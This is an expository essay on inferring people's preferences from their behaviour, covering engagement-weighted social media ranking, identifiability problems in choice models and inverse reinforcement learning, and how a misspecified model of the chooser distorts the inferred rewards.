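The remaining argument for taking human data as given is scale. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues describe how choice modellers pick variables and equations by hand, which is slow and often subjective. Machine-learning methods can take in text, images and continuous streams of data, and nobody could write a utility function by hand for everything that appears in a feed. Machine learning was also more accurate on new data in most of the comparisons they reviewed, although usually against the simplest logit model (discussed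 in a later section).

Van Cranenburgh and colleagues also point out that only choice modellers can check whether the numbers in their models are plausible, because those numbers have a meaning. For example, a higher price should make an option less attractive, and an hour of travel time should be worth close to the average wage. The weights inside a neural network have no such interpretation. Testing won't reveal that the network has learned something absurd if it happens to predict well in the test data.

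Held-out data are also a guide only to new cases that resemble the old ones. Breiman wrote that the theory of algorithmic modelling makes one assumption, that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. His own ozone project shows how easily that assumption can fail. On the worst days, the authorities told government workers not to drive to work. Accurate warnings the evening before would have kept more cars off the road and so changed the ozone level the model was meant to predict. The economist Robert Lucas made a version of this objection in 1976, arguing that a model that leaves out people's reasons may fail when the rules change and people adapt. Pereira, who favours prediction as an aim in its own right, accepts Lucas's objection.

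### Where the weights come from

The argument from accuracy applies to a ranked feed's predictions but not to its weights. Engineers can compare a predicted reply rate of 6% with how often users reply. They can't check the weight of 13.5 on a reply in the same way, because no record contains a reply's true value, so someone at the platform has to choose the weight. The platform can run experiments to find the weights that keep people on the site longest or bring them back most often, but then it has assumed that time or return visits measure value.

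Any set of weights involves strong assumptions. Each type of reaction has a fixed value whoever makes it, so a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. The values of different reactions add up. The weights also set how much each reaction counts relative to the others. Under the 2023 weights, one reply that the author answers counts as much as 150 likes. Part of that gap may compensate for replies being rarer than likes, but rarity alone would not produce that particular number.

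X's recent code shows how much these exchange rates can change. The company published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link then counted as much as 40 likes. A few months later, Peter Mick, who reads each release of the code, put a like at 0.708 points and a copied link at 20 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which makes the link worth about 28 likes. The benefit people get from a post they share is unlikely to have fallen by almost a third in that time. The number of signals has also grown. Twitter's ranking used ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of X's code, counts about sixty predicted reactions. More predictions give a fuller picture of what a user will do, but each one needs its own weight.

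### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had selected for each person, and hid them from view while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

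The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. Tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24). Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17). They also reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including anger and happiness. The researchers had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, since a platform benefits when its users return.

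When asked what they wanted to see, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's ten would beat a random one from the chronological ten about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the algorithm's selection scored 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Engagement therefore carries some information about what people say they want, but optimising for it gave them only slightly more of that overall, and less of it in political tweets.

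The study was limited to a single fortnight and to paid survey-takers, who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated isolated tweets instead of scrolling through a feed. The chronological feed also isn't a neutral baseline, because the algorithm influences whom people follow and what they write. Milli and colleagues note that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram's ranking, which followed users for up to three months, found no significant effect on users' hostility to political opponents.

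### Longer sessions and smaller benefits

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why people might spend more time on a feed that they barely prefer, even when the platform wants only to benefit its users. In the paper's model, the platform mistakenly assumes that people who stay longer are getting more out of it.

Each user in the model has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and gets an average value v from each post while its interest lasts. After each post there is a probability q that it is still interested. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen, and with probability p it moves on to the next one before the reflective self has a say. Time spent elsewhere is worth W per post. A session therefore has two parts. At first the reflective self is interested, for 1/(1 − q) posts on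 average, and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse alone keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which costs her W. Adding the parts gives:

posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Feed | p | q | Posts per session | Net benefit |
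|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the second feed from the third. In both, people went from two posts to five, but in one the benefit more than doubled and in the other it fell by three quarters. If the platform keeps making the feed harder to stop, sessions grow until the benefit reaches zero, and if it goes any further, the user quits. The paper proves that when a platform can change only p, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. This would explain why a heavy user suddenly deletes her account.

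Engagement can also mislead without impulse, when people need longer to get what they came for, as when they watch a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. But the paper proves that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit when no post is very hard to stop at and all posts have roughly the same value. The model provides no data on whether real platforms meet these conditions.

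The model also relies on the assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which a later section examines. It is itself a choice model, with two choosers instead of one. Without an account of how people choose, the session data would not support the claim that they are scrolling against their own interests.

### Signals other than engagement

One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten rated highest. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties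 in favour of tweets without such hostility. The test can't show what a platform could do with its full supply of posts, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked.

A platform also has far fewer survey answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a safe guide, instead of ranking every post by them. The platform could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length, the platform can keep using its behavioural data, but if it falls once sessions get long, the feed is probably too hard to stop. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. Users of the "harder to stop" feed above would say they had meant to read two posts, though they read five. Return visits are another possible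 signal, since the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Milli and colleagues mention a 2024 recommender system that uses the timing of return visits to estimate what people value on reflection.

X has meanwhile given more weight to a direct complaint, the "not interested" button. According to Mick, the button's weight went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in the latest release. At that weight, a predicted 1.3% chance that a user will press the button cancels out a like predicted with certainty. A press is closer to a stated preference than a click is, but the platform still has to decide how many likes one press should cancel out.

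The same release includes labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, the ranking leaves predicted replies to such a post out of its score. Mick could not confirm that the rule was already in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. If it is, X discounts replies that a post seems to have pushed for, which requires a judgement about why people replied.

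## When behaviour fits more than one set of preferences

People may reply to a post because they value the exchange or because the post pushed them into replying, and reply counts would look the same either way. Economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that several sets of preferences would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Choice models have this problem even when the analyst is right about how people choose.

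### Why many rewards fit the same choices

Under the softmax rule, the log-odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their long-run values, Q. Choices therefore don't reveal the level of Q in a state. They also don't show how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards. For example, a commuter who buys an annual bus pass may enjoy owning it, or she may want the cheap rides.

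In Rust's study of bus engines there were 90 mileage levels and two actions, which makes 180 unknown rewards. The data provide one log-odds per mileage level, so 90 numbers are missing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the shortfall is always one number per state, and they describe every reward that fits. Pick any numbers v(s) as the values of the states. Exactly one reward then produces the observed behaviour with those values:

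r(s, a) = σ log P(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)

If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is σ times the logarithm of its probability. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator, which fits any behaviour perfectly without explaining it. If the commuter buys a pass in 90% of years, her reward is −0.11 for buying one and −2.30 for not buying. Nothing that happens later has any value to her, so the model predicts that she will keep buying passes at the same rate after the bus company stops accepting them.

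The formula also works for any discount factor 0 ≤ β < 1, so Rust could not tell a short-sighted Zurcher from a far-sighted one after allowing the cost function to take any shape.

The problem would be worse in a model without noise. If people always took the best action, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, because every action would be equally good. Under the softmax rule, someone indifferent between two actions would take each half the time, so zero reward doesn't fit a person who usually chooses one of them. But the estimate of how strong that preference is depends on the assumed noise as well as on the data.

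### Reward shaping

Another way to see the ambiguity is to start from a reward r that fits and pick any function h of the state. The following reward fits too:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Machine-learning researchers call this reward shaping. It adds a state's h to the person's reward when she enters that state and subtracts it when she leaves. Over a whole sequence of states, the extra terms cancel except for −h at the starting state, which is the same whatever she does. Van der Laan and colleagues note that every reward that produces the same behaviour has this form.

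Suppose β is 0.9 and σ is 1. From the starting state, action x gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 1, while action y gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2. The only action in either state is to exit, which gives a reward of 0. If h is −2 in state 1 and 0 everywhere else, the shaped reward for x is 1 + 0.9 × (−2), or −0.8, and the shaped reward for leaving state 1 is 0 − (−2), or 2. The total value of x is then −0.8 + 0.9 × 2, or 1, the same as without shaping.

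| | True reward | Shaped reward | Log of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action x | 1 | −0.8 | −0.31 |
| Action y | 0 | 0 | −1.31 |
| Exit from state 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Exit from state 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted share of x | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Predicted share of x after swapping destinations | 73% | 7% | 73% |

The last row shows what happens if x leads to state 2 and y to state 1. Under the true reward nothing changes, because both destinations are worth nothing. Under the shaped reward, x is now worth −0.8 and y is worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, so the person nearly always takes y. No amount of data from the original setting could have shown the analyst which prediction was right. The trivial estimator gets the right answer only by luck. If the person's true reward had been the one in the middle column, she would have chosen x 7% of the time, but the estimator would still have predicted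 73%.

Whether the prediction fails depends on how the analyst defines the reward. The shaped reward includes a penalty of 1.8 for arriving in state 1. In the original setting only x leads there, so a reward that depends on the state and the action assigns the penalty to x, where it stays after the swap. If the analyst had attached the penalty to the arrival, it would have moved to y, and the prediction would have remained 73%. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this second kind of shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. But the analyst can't tell from the choices which part of a reward belongs to the action and which to the arrival.

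### Goals and ways of planning

The discussion so far has assumed that the analyst knows how people turn their goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the analyst knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

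Any reward then fits if it comes with a suitable planner. The car owner's bus tickets are consistent with all of these accounts:

- He likes the bus and is good at getting what he likes.
- He dislikes the bus and reliably picks what he dislikes.
- He has no preferences and follows a fixed routine.

A natural response is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest account. The formal version measures the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so a pair that needs 20 more bits starts out about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help:

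1. Running a planner on a reward produces the behaviour. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for the behaviour, and can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into a pair that fits. For example, the planner can ignore the reward and replay the behaviour, with the reward set to zero. Or the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This reward is as empty as the trivial estimator.
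3. These empty pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits can be.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. The exact opposite of the person's true reward is therefore about as simple as the true reward.

They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

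One premise of the argument is that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that simple operations such as picking the largest number take little code. This premise is necessary because someone could invent a language that writes the true pair as a single 0. Ordinary programming languages meet it. According to the paper's appendix, Occam's razor still fails if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

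The claim that the true pair is much longer than the empty ones is weaker, because Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. They point out that a full account of a person must record the size of each of her biases, that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have not produced a simple recipe. But the biases affect behaviour, so even the shortest program for the behaviour has to contain them. If people do act by planning towards goals, that program may already contain something close to the true goals and planner. The true pair would then be only a few bits longer than the empty ones, and the razor wouldn't rule it out but wouldn't identify it either. The paper doesn't estimate the difference in length. Step 4 doesn't depend on the conjecture, so the problem of the reversed reward remains even if the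 difference is small.

The argument also treats every possible planner as a candidate, including one that always seeks the worst outcome. Few people would believe that a commuter plans this way, and ruling out that planner removes the reversed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann would accept this but call it a normative assumption. They note that people often agree about what others want, so people must share such assumptions. Their result therefore shows that some assumption about rationality is unavoidable, but not that it has to be strong or controversial.

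Finally, the argument allows only behaviour as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann explore using internal reasoning as well, with the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could see her reasoning could tell them apart. If Alice were a computer program, the variable names would show which calculation she was doing, but brains have no such labels, so someone would first have to work out what each brain state stands for.

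### Fixing the reward of one action

In practice, analysts add assumptions until only one reward fits. Most often, they assume they already know the reward of one action in every state, which supplies the missing number for each state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction, in which readers decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on, which let them separate the enjoyment of an episode from the anticipation of later ones.

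Zero is a plausible value for not reading a story. It is harder to defend for a business that closes. Suppose half of all investors who have a one-off chance to buy a ship take it, so that buying is worth exactly as much as not buying. The ship will earn 1 million dollars next year and then fetch 10 million as scrap. With β at 0.9, the cost of buying it must be 0.9 × 11, or 9.9 million. An analyst who knows the earnings but assumes that scrapping pays nothing infers a cost of only 0.9 million. If σ is 1 million, the two models make these predictions:

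| Policy | Share who buy, true model | Share who buy, scrap value set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 50% | 50% |
| Grant of 1 million | 73% | 73% |
| Subsidy for half the cost | 99% | 61% |

Both models correctly predict the effect of the grant, because it adds 1 million to the value of buying regardless of the cost. The effect of the proportional subsidy depends on the cost, which the analyst has badly underestimated. If the ship were going to lose 1 million next year, the analyst would infer a cost of −0.9 million. Halving that cost would make buying less attractive, so the predicted share would fall to 39%, although the real subsidy would raise the actual share to 98%.

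Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, found a reversal of this kind in a model of American farmland. An earlier study of when owners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero, for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added farmland resale prices, which give some information about the land's long-run value, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. The two versions predicted the same long-run response to crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause. Using the resale prices this way required further assumptions about the land market.

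Analysts can instead restrict the shape of the reward, for example by assuming that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage. This reduces the number of unknowns without fixing any of them in advance, but assuming the wrong shape can also leave analysts confident in a wrong answer.

### Assuming that people know the odds

The calculations above also require p(s′|s, a), the probabilities the person had in mind when she chose. Analysts usually assume rational expectations and estimate these probabilities from the records, as Rust did for Zurcher. If the assumption is wrong, the analyst mistakes a false belief for a preference. For example, if a commuter drives because she wrongly thinks the bus takes an hour, an analyst who assumes she knows the true time of 25 minutes will conclude that she dislikes buses.

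When the goal is obvious, researchers can instead assume the reward and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, which let them infer from the direction of each serve what the players believed about their chances. Few settings have such a clear goal, and nobody can recover both the reward and the beliefs from behaviour alone if neither is restricted.

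Analysts also usually assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. The 2024 paper *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that two rewards can produce the same behaviour under one way of discounting and different behaviour under another. A reward can therefore fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still be wrong because the analyst assumed the wrong kind of discounting.

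### Watching the same person in two settings

Data from a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove that a person's behaviour in two environments is enough to recover the reward, up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently in where actions lead or in how much the person discounts the future.

In the two-state example, the log-odds of x before the swap equal the difference in reward between x and y plus 0.9 times the difference in value between states 1 and 2. The swap reverses the sign of the second term, so averaging the two log-odds leaves only the difference in reward. If the person chooses x 73% of the time in both settings, the log-odds are 1 each time. The reward for x is therefore 1 higher than the reward for y, and the two states are equally valuable, which rules out the shaped reward. The general level of reward in the starting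 state remains unknown, but it can't affect her choices, because both actions share it and she never returns.

This remedy requires the person's tastes to stay the same across the two settings. The settings must also differ enough. Cao and colleagues warn that otherwise small errors in the estimated behaviour can become large errors in the reward. Suppose that instead of swapping the destinations, the analyst observes two people with the same tastes whose discount factors are 0.90 and 0.91. An error of one percentage point in one of their choice probabilities would then shift the estimated difference between x and y by about 4.5, when the true difference is 1. In the swapped setting, the same error would shift it by about 0.025.

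An analyst who can choose the settings can narrow down a person's preferences further. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for a learner who can observe the person in any environment it chooses, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Robotics researchers can sometimes run such experiments in simulation, but a bank or a bus company rarely can. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Rawat and Rust's account, proves that enough variety between environments allows predictions in a new one even if the reward remains partly unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains in all these cases, because it arises even when the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation.

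### Questions that don't need the full reward

Sometimes every reward that fits gives the same answer, and the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. The grant for ship buyers was one such case. Kalouptsidi and colleagues set out conditions for a wide range of counterfactual predictions:

| Change | Do all the rewards that fit predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a fixed amount to the reward of an action | Yes |
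| Removing an action | Yes, with extra conditions if some states disappear too |
| Changing a reward by a percentage | Only in special cases |
| Giving one group the rewards of another | Only in special cases |
| Changing where actions lead | Generally not |

These results apply to models that don't restrict the shape of the reward. Behaviour can be reliably predicted after a new action is added if the action's reward is a known mixture of the rewards of existing actions. A car-share doesn't meet this condition for a commuter who has only ever walked or taken the bus. Welfare is harder to predict than behaviour, because rewards that imply the same behaviour can imply different gains in welfare.

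Van der Laan and colleagues use the trivial estimator to compare plans. Shaping changes the value of every plan by the same amount, so the difference in value between two plans is the same under every reward that fits the behaviour. An analyst can therefore treat the logarithms of the choice probabilities as the true rewards when comparing plans. In the two-state example, always choosing x beats always choosing y by 1 under the true reward, and by −0.31 − (−1.31) = 1 under the logarithms. The same method gives how much users lose when a platform removes an option and they choose again from the rest. It works only if the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same.

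When rewards that fit the same behaviour give different answers, the analyst can report the range of answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, calculate such ranges under mild assumptions, for instance that entry costs are positive. They reconsidered a 2007 study of three ways to subsidise exporters, which had ranked subsidies on export revenue first and subsidies for the cost of entering a foreign market last. That ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if a firm recovers the same amount on leaving the market in all conditions. Without that assumption, subsidies for entry costs could rank first.

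A range can be too wide to guide a decision, and analysts who need a single number still have to fix some quantities. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) proposes starting from the policy question and fixing the quantities that make its answer least sensitive to small errors. For the ship subsidy, an analyst could look up scrap prices instead of setting them to zero.

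## When the model of the chooser is wrong

Most of the ambiguities described so far arise even when the analyst knows exactly how people choose. In practice she has only a rough model, which adds errors of its own. Statisticians call the mismatch between the model and how people actually choose misspecification. More data won't correct it, because a larger sample only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The calculation doesn't reveal the problem either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that it still produces a well-defined reward when people don't choose in the assumed way, but that reward need not be theirs.

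A softmax model of a commuter includes assumptions, any of which can be wrong, about how consistent she is, which options she had, what she believed about them and how she weighed the present against the future.

### The wrong noise level

Roboticists usually describe noise with a rationality coefficient, which is 1/σ in the softmax rule, so a higher coefficient means less noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers had often set the coefficient to 1 or used one value for every kind of evidence.

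Suppose a route planner asks a distracted commuter five times whether he would rather take the quiet route or the fast one. The quiet route is worth 1 more to him, but his coefficient is only 0.5, so he picks it 62% of the time. There is about a 28% chance that most of his five answers will favour the fast route. Suppose three of them do. The planner is comparing two hypotheses, that the quiet route is worth 1 more or 1 less, and starts from even odds. The odds become 1.6 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis if the planner uses the correct coefficient, and 148 to 1 if it uses a coefficient of 5.

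Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality coefficient rises. Assuming too low a coefficient does less harm. If the person always chooses well, her true reward still fits her choices as well as any other reward does, but the robot is less sure of that reward than it could be.

The researchers first gave each simulated person a few known goals and estimated the coefficient from the resulting behaviour. This worked about as well as knowing the true coefficient, and much better than using the default of 1 when people were very noisy. Fitting the coefficient also helped with some biases that the softmax rule leaves out, such as short-sightedness, but it didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The researchers then tested seven real users, who gave demonstrations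 with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting improved the results from demonstrations but made little difference to those from comparisons, which users answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the assumed noise level does not affect how the inferred reward ranks plans. Softmax behaviour depends only on the reward multiplied by a coefficient that sets the noise level, so a wrong coefficient just rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to put an upper limit on the loss from a wrong coefficient. This limit grows with the square of the error, so it is 25 times as high for a 50% error as for a 10% error.

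These results are compatible with the simulations. Stretching is harmless if the data are unlimited, the reward can take any size and all the evidence is of one kind. The route planner didn't meet the first two conditions, because it had only five answers and two candidate rewards. The third condition isn't met when a robot learns from both clumsy demonstrations and easy comparisons, and if it applies one coefficient to both, it will give the demonstrations too much weight.

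### The wrong choice set

An option can be missing from a person's choice set because she didn't notice it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts, because its packaging is flashy. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

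The harm depends on which options the analyst adds or leaves out. Suppose the second commuter would rank the car first, the bus second and walking last, but can only take the bus or walk, so she takes the bus. An analyst who assumes all three were available would correctly conclude that she prefers the bus to walking, but wrongly conclude that she prefers the bus to the car. If the analyst also leaves out walking, they would draw only the wrong conclusion.

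Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes with demonstrations of routes across grids containing lava. They measured how much reward a robot lost compared with one that knew the real choice set. Three of their five kinds of mistake show the pattern:

| Robot's assumed choice set | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adds some options and omits others, but the best option was really available | 0.00 | 1.2 |
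| Adds a best option that the person didn't have | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Adds such an option and also omits some real ones | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot usually did as well as it would have with the right choice set. The largest losses came when the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's list. In one case the robot concluded that the person wanted a long route with a lot of lava, when she had picked the least bad route available to her.

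The researchers suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes it less likely that real options are missing. This protects against the worst case but not the mistake about the car. They also prove that the losses average out to zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and the real and assumed sets are as likely to be swapped as not. Real mistakes are probably more one-sided, since an analyst can easily overlook that someone couldn't afford an option or never noticed it. The researchers acknowledge that their randomly generated choice sets were unrealistic.

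### The wrong beliefs

Misjudged risks can mislead an analyst in the same way as the commuter's false belief about the length of the bus ride. Suppose a player can stop at a safe point worth 1 or continue past a lava pit to a goal worth θ. Falling into the pit is worth nothing. She thinks she has an 80% chance of reaching the goal, so she continues if θ is more than 1.25. Her real chance is 50%. If she continues, an analyst who assumes she knows this will conclude that θ is at least 2.

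Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated this kind of overconfidence on small grids, where 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The more the simulated players underestimated that figure, the larger the error in the inferred value of the goal. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An analyst who took them for skilled pilots might conclude that they were aiming for where they crashed.

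*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an analyst who also tries to infer an agent's beliefs about how the world works can find several that are consistent with its behaviour. The paper therefore looks for the range of actions the agent might take in a new situation, instead of a single prediction.

### When a lapse looks like a taste

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100. This switch is called present bias. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of it, divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where a higher k means more impatience. A constant discount rate can't explain the switch, because the 30-day delay would reduce the value of both sums by the same proportion.

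Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, study people like this with examples about finding somewhere to eat. Here is a version with invented numbers. A doughnut gives a woman 6 units of utility when she eats it and −4 one step later. A meal at a vegetarian café gives her 2 and then 4. The café is five steps away, and the shortest route passes the doughnut shop after three. With k set to 1, the two options look like this:

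| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Total without discounting | 2 | 6 |
| Value from the starting point | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Value at the door of the doughnut shop | 4.0 | 1.7 |

Suppose a woman sets out for a café every day. On two days out of three she ends up eating a doughnut instead, and on the third she reaches the café by another route. An analyst who applies the softmax rule to her meals will conclude that doughnuts are worth ln 2, or 0.69, more to her than the café. Without discounting, though, the café is worth 4 more to her than a doughnut.

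Evans and colleagues call her naive if she doesn't foresee the lapse and sophisticated if she does. A sophisticated walker might take a six-step detour to avoid the shop. From the starting point, she values the café by that route at 0.79, more than the doughnut. An analyst who assumes she is rational would have to explain the detour as a liking for long walks or as noise.

The researchers gave their model three episodes, in which a walker ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the detour to the café once. The model put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59, while a model without present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When the researchers showed the same episodes to 50 people, 54% said she preferred the café, which is close to an even split given the reported margin of error of 7 points. In a separate experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker favour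 the café rated temptation highest as an explanation for both the lapse and the detour. People do consider temptation when they interpret behaviour, but the evidence that they reach the model's conclusion is weak.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) uses a dual-system model, in which a reflective system makes the decisions but incurs a penalty for overruling an impulsive one. Suppose the impulsive system values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the reflective system values the doughnut at −1 and the kale at 1. The person chooses kale if the penalty per unit of impulse overruled is at most 2. When she orders for tomorrow, the impulsive system's preference is weaker because it discounts the future more heavily. With discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the reflective one, the highest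 penalty at which she chooses kale rises to 3.3. A person whose penalty is 3 will therefore eat a doughnut today and order kale for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich gave a rational-choice algorithm simulated data from such people, along with the true discount factors. The algorithm inferred that they liked doughnuts, because they ate one whenever they started near the shop. An assistant that acted on this result would give them doughnuts when, by the reflective system's values, they would be better off with nothing. A dual-system algorithm recovered the right preferences, but reliably only if it made the right assumption about whether the impulsive system expects to be overruled.

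### How much a small error matters

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences. Hong and colleagues were fairly optimistic that it does, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, were not.

Hong and colleagues do prove one discouraging result. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, they can take any data set and construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. To do this, they change her behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which would be an extraordinary coincidence in real life. Under two conditions, they obtain a much better result:

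average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices in the situations she meets, and c is a positive constant. One condition is that only one reward fits the data, which often isn't true. The other is that the logarithm of each choice probability, as a function of the unknown reward, curves downwards by at least an amount set by c. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate should never make her switch to vanilla. Even a simple navigation problem can violate this second condition.

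The guarantee can also be very loose. Suppose there are two actions, no reward is larger than 1, and the analyst uses a discount factor of 0.91 for a person whose actual discount factor is 0.90. The paper's formula then gives an upper bound of 4.4 on the divergence. By comparison, a model that predicts 50% for an option the person chooses 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37.

The experiments were more encouraging, since the error in the reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence. The researchers trained an imitator on Lunar Lander data from ten players and mixed it into a model of a skilled pilot. As the imitator's share increased, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This was an easy test, though, because the position was the only unknown and each step moved the model directly towards the imitator that stood in for the real players.

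Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function and ask for a guarantee that covers every case. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all plans in the same order. They object that Hong and colleagues' measure can give a tiny distance between rewards that rank plans in opposite orders. On their scale, any error in the assumed discount factor or about where actions lead makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, and two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated.

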